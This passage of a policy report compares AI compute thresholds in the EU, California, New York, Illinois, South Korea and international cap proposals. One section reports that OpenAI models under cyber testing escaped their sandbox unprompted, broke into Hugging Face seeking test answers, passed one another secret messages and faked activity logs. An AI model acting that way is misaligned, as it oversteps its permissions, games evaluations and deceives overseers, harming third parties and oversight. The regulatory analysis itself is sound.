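| 2.5 × 10^25 | $17.5 million | Known | 2 × 10^25 | Yes |

The middle two rows describe identical work, but the company's legal position depends on whether the original developer has disclosed its model's training compute, so the company has good reason to ask for that figure. In the two "yes" rows, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties, although its technical documentation need only cover what it changed. The Commission expects few companies to be in this position for now.

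Who holds the weights may also matter. If the company fine-tunes the model by sending its data through the original developer's online interface, the Commission may conclude that the developer made the modification.

The rules can leave a gap when the original model is below 10^25. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 6 × 10^24 has used far more than a third of the original compute, so it becomes the provider. Because it started from the first developer's parameters, it must also count that developer's compute, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and triggers the presumption. But a company that adds 1.5 × 10^24 to a model of 9 × 10^24 has used only a sixth, so it is not a provider under the indicative test, even though the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The original developer's model is also below the threshold, so nobody has to notify the Commission unless the Commission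 steps in.

### The extra duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 contains these duties, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds four more for models with systemic risk:

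- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, wherever in development, sale or use they arise;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and other attacks.

Open-source models are normally exempt from some ordinary duties, but a provider in this category loses that exemption. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which has a safety and security chapter for this group alone, or by justifying another method to the Commission.

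These duties are heavier than the reports required by the 2023 American order, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission can demand information and test the model at any point in its lifecycle, which the guidelines count from the start of the large pre-training run. It can also require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

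### Enforcement so far

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and developers already training or planning a model above the threshold had two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission could rule on exceptions and designate models from the start, but it could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. A few days before its enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

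Its first formal step came three weeks later. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August the AI Office sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for those in the systemic-risk category. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes a shift from very cooperative supervision to an expectation that companies have their documents ready.

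*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, reports that by late November the Commission was also pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and of reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In the best-known incident, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The threshold was of limited use there. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so its application to the case was unclear, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). But the Act can still cover a model kept in-house, because the Commission regards internal use as placing a model on the market if, for example, the use is essential to a service that the company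 sells in the EU.

Much less is public about the presumption itself. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. As far as the public record shows, by early December 2026 the Commission had not published the list, announced any designation or ruling on a request for an exception, or released a count of notifications. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether developers near the threshold are notifying the Commission, contesting the presumption, or doing neither. In an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute.

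### Calls to change the figure

Few models were above 10^25 when the negotiators chose it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) expected tens of models to cross it in the following months. He reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that it had not committed to doing so.

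The Act's definition supports the complaint. The category is meant for models that match the most advanced, and a threshold that catches dozens of models no longer singles those out. Requests for exceptions could correct the error one model at a time, but each needs an assessment by an office whose AI safety unit had about 40 people in the autumn. Raising the threshold would be quicker, but it would no longer automatically cover frontier models trained efficiently enough to fall below the new figure, and the Commission would then have to find and designate them.

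The Commission has at least done preparatory work on a different measure. Its research arm ran a pool of outside experts on classifying models, who produced six reports (JRC, 2025). In one of them, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose identifying high-impact capabilities by benchmark scores, with an update every six months. Legislators could have revised the compute figure in 2026, when they amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus package, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began, still has 10^25.

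## A threshold combined with company size: California and other US states

The EU AI Act applies its 10^25 presumption to developers regardless of size. California's lawmakers have twice paired a compute threshold, set at 10^26 operations, with a financial one, both times in bills written by State Senator Scott Wiener. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used the cost of training the model. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the developer's annual revenue.

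### SB 1047: compute and the cost of training

SB 1047 regulated "covered models", defined until the end of 2026 as models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The developer had to assess that cost reasonably, using average cloud prices at the start of training. For fine-tuned versions, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million.

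Because a model had to meet both conditions, the harder one determined whether it was covered. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the cost passed $100 million. If rental prices had then halved, the same $100 million would have bought 2.9 × 10^26. Cheaper computing would have raised the effective compute threshold year after year, although Anderljung and colleagues had wanted it to fall as algorithms improved.

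From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation. But AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* kept the dollar amounts in the statute and raised them each year with inflation. The agency could therefore have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, about $7 million of chip time, without extending the bill to any more models that cost less than $100 million to train.

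The duties were heavier than those in any earlier American rule. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, developers would have had to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down.

In his veto message, Newsom argued against the threshold, saying that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*), because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

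The objection about small models points to a real gap. The protein model ESM3, for example, used only about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the bill's figure. But the 2023 federal order had addressed such models by setting a lower threshold for those trained on biological data, so the objection is a better argument for adding a second threshold than for having none. Newsom's message did not propose another figure or trigger.

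### What the state's experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise the state. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) sorted possible thresholds by whether they measure the company, the cost of building the model, the model's abilities, or its effects once people use it. The group considered training compute the most attractive cost measure for now, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes.

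The California Report on Frontier AI Policy was sceptical of generic measures of company size such as headcount, since a small AI company can build a very capable model. It described thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed effects as promising but hard to apply. It also recommended that the state be able to replace a metric that had stopped working, as well as change the threshold's value.

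The report did not endorse any bill, but Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which followed its advice to combine compute with another measure. The legislature chose company revenue as that measure, although the group had been wary of company-level measures.

### SB 53: compute first, then revenue

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which has three nested definitions:

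- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the developer's later modifications as well as the original run.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, including someone who only intends to use that much compute.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenues, together with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

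The federal FRONTIER Act later copied the first definition nearly word for word. Compute alone is enough to bring a company under the California law, which was not the case under SB 1047, but a company covered only on that basis has light duties.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute condition | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
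| Money condition | Compute for training the model cost more than $100 million | Developer and affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year |
| Duties above the compute line only | None | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Added duties above both lines | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, incident reports | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; publish summaries of risk assessments; report regularly to the state on risks from internal use |
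| Who can change the compute figure | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature |

Revenue matters only once a company has crossed the compute threshold. A laboratory with $2 billion in sales whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under SB 53, however capable that model is. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer on the day it began a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, even if it had never sold any AI. As under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up above the threshold with billions from investors but few sales would have only the lighter duties. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers, so the start-up would not face this penalty for failing to report an incident.

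Wiener and his colleagues narrowed the bill during 2025. A July version set the revenue threshold at $100 million. By September, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, they had raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

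SB 53, which Newsom signed, is open to his own objection to SB 1047 because it ignores every model trained with under 10^26 operations. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for another law. The objection has less force against SB 53 because its duties are mostly to publish and report, so a dangerous small model mainly escapes disclosure requirements rather than safety standards.

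### Reviewing the definitions

In place of the Attorney General's power, SB 53 requires a yearly review by the state's Department of Technology, which can recommend changes to the three definitions but cannot make them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions so that "frontier model" still applies to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" still applies to well-resourced companies.

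The law requires the department to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of outsiders including the open-source community, how early a developer can tell that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether anyone else can check. The last three closely match the advantages Heim and Koessler claim for compute, and they count against capability tests. The review could therefore easily change the number but keep compute as the metric. Changing the number would matter, because Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations.

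The choice of companies to cover also remains open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes it as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already released, and a more capable model that it had not. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Without being told to, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

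Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI voluntarily identified its own models as the source. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, concluded that the law had not required a report. Officials, journalists and lawyers have given different explanations for this, which imply different fixes.

#### The compute line

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He did not say which threshold he meant, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, replied by listing several, including the compute threshold, a spending threshold and the law's figures for deaths and damage.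 Snow answered only that the office was still evaluating the thresholds. Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said that no company was above the thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The compute threshold alone could have excluded the incident. A developer has to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so the duty applies only if at least one of the models that broke out was trained above 10^26, even if OpenAI has trained some other model above that threshold. Snow gave no compute figure for either model that broke out.

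At the same hearing, Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, asked whether lawmakers should lower the threshold now that less capable models were doing dangerous things. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had searched its own test records and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Guru said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model.

#### The definition of an incident

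Even if both of OpenAI's models had been trained with far more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would probably not have required a report. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the breach against each of them in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. The table is based on their analysis.

| Kind of incident | What else must be true | The July breach |
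|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury results | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The harm comes from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Limited financial harm |
| Loss of control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

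The third entry is surprising because the enacted text counts a loss of control only once somebody has been hurt. People would expect a frontier AI law to cover a model escaping its developer's control, and a 2025 California Senate press release on SB 53 listed loss of control and major cyberattacks as examples of what companies would have to report.

The remaining question is whether the models deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the models might have, but the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in late August, when the research group METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs comes close to what the statute describes.

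The harder condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets it, since the damage fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. One could argue that it does, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the breach involved both. No court has ruled on this. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the breach.

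The Office of Emergency Services has leaned towards this explanation since the hearing. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This statement about incidents would make little sense if the office's reason had been the models' training compute.

#### Models still in testing

The statute excludes safety evaluations only from its deception category, and only if they are designed to bring out deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill, so the exclusion probably does not apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

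Developers must report incidents even when the model involved is not on the market. The state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Other parts of the law apply only when a model is released. A developer publishes its transparency report when it deploys a model, so the public had no such report on OpenAI's unreleased model. A model still in training may also fall outside the law if it has not yet passed 10^26 operations, because the definition refers to the compute with which a developer *trained* the model, not the compute it plans to use.

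The definition of an incident is therefore the best-supported reason California received no mandatory report. A lower compute threshold would not have changed the outcome in July unless the legislature had also changed that definition. Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information, since the form requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved.

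#### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes so. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested. The bill did not require the model to have deceived or hurt anyone, so in that respect the breach fits SB 1047 better than SB 53. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made a similar argument. SB 1047 would also have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

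### Proposals to amend the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

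OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, but it is tailored closely to that incident. It would exclude a model that escaped its sandbox and tampered only with its own developer's systems. Arnold and Llerena suggest a broader principle, that developers should report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if no harm followed, and an agency could refine the list by regulation as it learned more. OpenAI's request, as Constantin describes it, would not change the compute threshold.

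Newsom responded in September with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order led to a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency prepared with outside experts and published on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

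None of the proposals in that summary changes the 10^26 line or the $500 million line. But the summary says that "all AI companies" would have to follow the baseline standards. Read literally, that would apply the standards regardless of training compute, even to a start-up with a small model, which both of Wiener's bills tried to avoid. If the state means only the companies that SB 53 already covers, much heavier duties would depend on a line that the legislature chose for a disclosure law. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. The Department of Technology's first review of the definitions is also due then.

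### New York and Illinois

New York began with a design closer to SB 1047. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. A model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's rate, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is far below California's threshold and slightly below the EU's.

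Before signing the act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul secured changes that brought it close to SB 53. The heavier duties now apply to companies with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million, so a company no longer has to add up its compute spending to know whether they apply.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which also places its duties on frontier developers. The Illinois and New York laws are similar in substance to California's, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena add that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically. In each state, a developer's duty to report therefore depends on whether the model counts as a frontier model and whether the incident is one of the same four kinds. The Hugging Face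 breach was arguably not reportable in California under this definition.

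## Thresholds in other countries and in international proposals

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, three weeks after California's SB 53, and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called it the first law in the world to set safety duties for frontier AI, although the EU's duties had applied since the previous August. The threshold matters less in South Korea than in the EU or California, because a model above it must meet two more conditions before its developer has any safety duties, and the law provides no way to extend those duties to a model below it.

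### South Korea: three conditions at once

The Act itself contains no figure. Article 32, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates as the "obligation to ensure AI safety", applies to systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a standard that the government sets by decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release from the drafting stage, gives the reasons for choosing 10^26: advances in AI technology and foreign practice, namely 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California and "the U.S." By then President Trump had revoked the federal order, so California's was the only enacted American law with that figure. (The English translation wrongly adds "per second" to the figure.)

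The ministry did not estimate what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Biden's 2023 order as the reference point for most American state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. Governments that agree on 10^26 have therefore mostly followed one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right.

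The fullest account of how the Korean threshold works comes from BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a comment letter from a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. Article 32 covers an AI only if all of the following are true:

- its cumulative training compute has reached 10^26 operations;
- its developer built it, and someone operates it, with state-of-the-art AI technology;
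- it risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The second condition lets models drop out of the law as the frontier advances, without anyone changing the threshold. The third concerns risk directly. But both require judgement, so a developer can no longer determine whether the law applies to it by calculation alone, which was the main attraction of a compute threshold. Elsewhere in the same letter, BSA treats any model above 10^26 as covered, which suggests that companies expect the threshold to decide most cases.

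The final decree probably contains safety provisions, though accounts conflict. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, listed the three conditions when the law took effect, and BSA, a member of the ministry's review group, still gave 10^26 as the current figure in August. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes the text signed on 21 January 2026 as only setting starting dates and repealing an older regulation, with no safety provisions.

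It is unclear which models the law covers. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met the compute standard, though the government expected some to do so soon. But CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all on sale by then, were each trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government may have relied on figures that developers had confirmed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside the law, however capable they are, because they were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

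#### Counting, and who has the duty

A developer covered by Article 32 has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The ministry's draft notice on how to comply, which was open for comment in August 2026, counts all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning. Developers may leave out computation that did not substantially contribute to the AI's performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define a substantial contribution.

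The draft would also give the full set of duties to any company that substantially changes an AI so that it becomes covered. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and another company fine-tunes it with 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the change counts as substantial, the second company has to assess risks from the whole life of the model, including a training run it did not carry out and whose data it has never seen. The original developer has no duties, because its own model was below the threshold. Under the EU's indicative test, the second company would not become the provider, since it added only about 6% of the original compute. BSA asks the ministry to limit such a company's duties to the risks that its own changes create. That is reasonable for the company, but nobody would then be responsible for the original training, which used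 about 94% of the total compute.

The draft requires a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident, an account of the initial response within seven days of that report, and the results within 15 days of it. It counts actual harm to someone's fundamental rights as an incident. Since the Korean constitution protects privacy and property, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might be reportable in Korea even though nobody was hurt.

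#### Criticism from both sides

South Korea's penalties are small. According to DigitalToday, fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has suspended them for at least a year. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a think tank that generally favours light regulation, still calls the compute threshold a blunt obligation and prefers oversight based on how systems perform.

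Security specialists object that Korea's AI Basic Act is too weak. DigitalToday reported in June 2026 that a forum speaker named Jeong argued that control should depend on a model's actual ability to carry out attacks instead of on FLOP. Article 32 requires a developer to submit its risk-management results, but nothing in it would let the government stop the release of a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities on its own. In August, ten lawmakers led by Kim Seong-won proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk models on grounds of national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). That would give Korea a power like the European Commission's to designate a model below the compute threshold. BSA expects the ministry's review group, set up in March 2026, to consider whether cumulative compute is still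 the right standard.

### Countries that use other triggers

Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally, however much compute went into it. A March 2024 draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars would have treated foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or scale of use as "critical AI", but it left the level blank.

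In February 2024 the United Kingdom's Conservative government suggested using training compute and benchmark scores together to identify the models that future rules might cover, but it named no figure. The Labour government elected that July promised requirements for developers of "the most powerful" models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, the country's AI Security Institute has tested models by agreement with the companies.

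Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 has neither a compute threshold nor fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance. An earlier draft by members of the ruling party would have let the government designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale.

India tried using reliability as a trigger for regulation. In March 2024 its technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering under-tested or unreliable models. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement within about two weeks. The guidelines it published in November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

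Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024 that regulates systems mainly by how they are used, as the original European proposal did, and adds duties for general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk. The Senate's text defines that risk by its possible effects and sets no training-compute threshold.

These governments have less reason than California or the EU to regulate the developers of the largest models specifically. Apart from China and, to a lesser extent, the United Kingdom, their countries have few such developers, and their citizens mostly use AI as a finished service. A trigger based on use or influence also covers foreign services, but it does not apply to a model until someone offers it to the public. Other governments are moving towards duties on developers. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reports that Australia is preparing a law on mandatory risk assessment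 and incident reporting.

### Proposals for an international cap

Governments have so far left compute figures out of their international statements on AI safety. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, companies promised to set their own limits on acceptable risk. Researchers and campaigners, however, have proposed that states jointly ban training above a fixed amount of compute.

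Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would be lowered as algorithms improved. That November, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty centered on a "global compute cap" that an international agency would enforce. The proposals that specify a number differ by a factor of a thousand.

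Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping training at **10^27 operations** in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), together with a limit of 10^20 operations per second on running a model. He aims to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while allowing powerful tools that lack one of the three. The speed limit covers a risk that the training cap misses, which is that a developer can make a finished model more dangerous by running it much faster. Existing models were below 10^27 operations, so the cap would have blocked the next generation without requiring any model to be withdrawn.

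**10^25 operations.** The campaign group PauseAI would forbid training general models more powerful than GPT-4 until their safety can be guaranteed. It counts a model as more powerful if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, it has more than 10^12 parameters, or it is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. GPT-4 is the reference point because millions of people had used it without catastrophe. Outside estimates put GPT-4's own training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the compute limit is slightly stricter than a limit set at GPT-4's level.

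*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, contains a draft agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10^24 operations. It would also ban post-training above 10^23 operations, because people could otherwise keep improving powerful existing models. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could continue under monitoring. States would have to account for clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers do more under the cap.

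Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares proposed an even lower threshold in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that nobody knows where the danger begins, so the safest course is to monitor anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024. Eight chips that each peak at 2 × 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that rate, would perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year.

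### Why a ban often has a lower number than a reporting duty

One would expect the opposite. A ban costs far more than a report, so it ought to apply only to models that are more likely to be dangerous, which means larger ones. The point can be put as a rule: a duty is worth imposing on models of a given size if

p × s × H > c

where p is the chance that such a model is dangerous, H is the harm it would do, s is the share of that harm the duty prevents, and c is what the duty costs per model. Take a harm of $100 billion. A report that costs $1 million and prevents 1% of the harm is worthwhile if p is above 0.1%. A ban that costs $1 billion in lost benefits and prevents 90% is worthwhile only above about 1.1%. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who expects large, recoverable accidents would put a ban well above a reporting line.

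The MIRI authors expect human extinction. If the harm H is a thousand times larger, a ban is worthwhile when the chance of that harm is about one in 90,000, far below the 0.1% at which someone who expects the smaller harm would ask even for a report. The larger harm also lowers the chance that justifies a report, to about one in a million, so someone who expects it would still want reports on smaller models than the ones they would ban. The MIRI draft follows this order, with monitoring from 10^22 operations and a ban above 10^24. A ban has a lower threshold than a reporting law when it is meant to prevent a far worse outcome. The low threshold therefore depends mainly on estimates of how bad the worst outcome could be and how likely it is at each size, and people who reject those estimates have little reason to accept 10^24.

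Better algorithms are another reason to set a treaty's threshold low. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a fixed cap of 10^24 operations would, after a little over four years, allow what takes 10^26 today. States can take years to renegotiate a treaty, and a banned model that somebody trains anyway may be impossible to recall. When a reporting threshold becomes too high, regulators lose some information, but a legislature can correct the threshold later.

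A cap as low as 10^24 operations leaves a margin for cheating, because a state that exceeds it tenfold is still at 10^25. But a low cap is harder to verify, because small runs are hard to detect. The 25,000-chip cluster in the first section's example needs 58 days for 10^26 operations but only 14 hours for 10^24, so monthly inspections would probably miss the smaller run. This is why the MIRI draft controls chips as well as training. A group of 16 chips of the same kind would need about two and a half years to reach 10^24, which gives inspectors time to notice.

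A low cap also reaches many more developers. At the chip-rental rate that Heim and Koessler assume, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, which many universities and small companies can afford. Aguirre's cap would reach far fewer developers, but it offers little protection if a dangerous model can be trained with fewer than 10^27 operations.

### Compute thresholds in force in December 2026

None of the proposed caps is law. New York's act, which follows California's pattern, takes effect in 2027, and 김 reports that the state has begun registering the companies it covers. The table omits this act and the similar law in Illinois.

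| Regime | Number of operations | What is counted | Second condition | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (indicative) | More than 10^23 | Compute that contributes to the model's capabilities | Can generate text or speech, or images or video from text | Keep documentation; have a copyright policy; summarise training content | 2 August 2025 |
| EU, model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 | The same, including private synthetic data | None, but the developer can contest the presumption | Test the model; reduce risks; report incidents; protect the model | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
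| California, frontier developer | More than 10^26 | The original run and the developer's later modifications | None | Publish basic facts about new models; report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| California, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | The same | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk | January 2026 |
| South Korea | 10^26 or more | Cumulative training compute; a draft notice includes preprocessing and fine-tuning | State-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious harm | Manage risks throughout the model's life; submit the results to the ministry | 22 January 2026; fines suspended for at least a year |

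## First filter or final classification, and what duties should follow

Two laws can set the same compute threshold for different purposes. A threshold is a first filter if crossing it only leads someone to examine the model more closely, and the findings decide what else the developer must do. It is a final classification if crossing it settles the developer's duties, whatever anyone later learns about the model. A speed limit is a final classification, since a driver who exceeds it breaks the law even on an empty road. Heim and Koessler give the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments as an example of a filter. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a more thorough assessment only if it does.

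Most AI laws and bills fall between a first filter and a final classification. Where each one falls depends on what a developer must do after crossing the threshold and whether evidence about the model can later change the outcome.

| Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Can evidence about the model change the outcome? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order (revoked) | Reports to the government | The order set out no next step | Filter with nothing behind it |
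| EU, 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security | Yes: the Commission can release a model above the line or designate one below it | Between the two |
| South Korea, 10^26 | Risk management throughout the model's life | Partly: the model must also pose a broad and serious risk, but no model below the line can enter | Between the two |
| FRONTIER Act, 10^26 (bill) | Reports, with more duties for richer companies | Yes, to add restrictions: the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Between the two |
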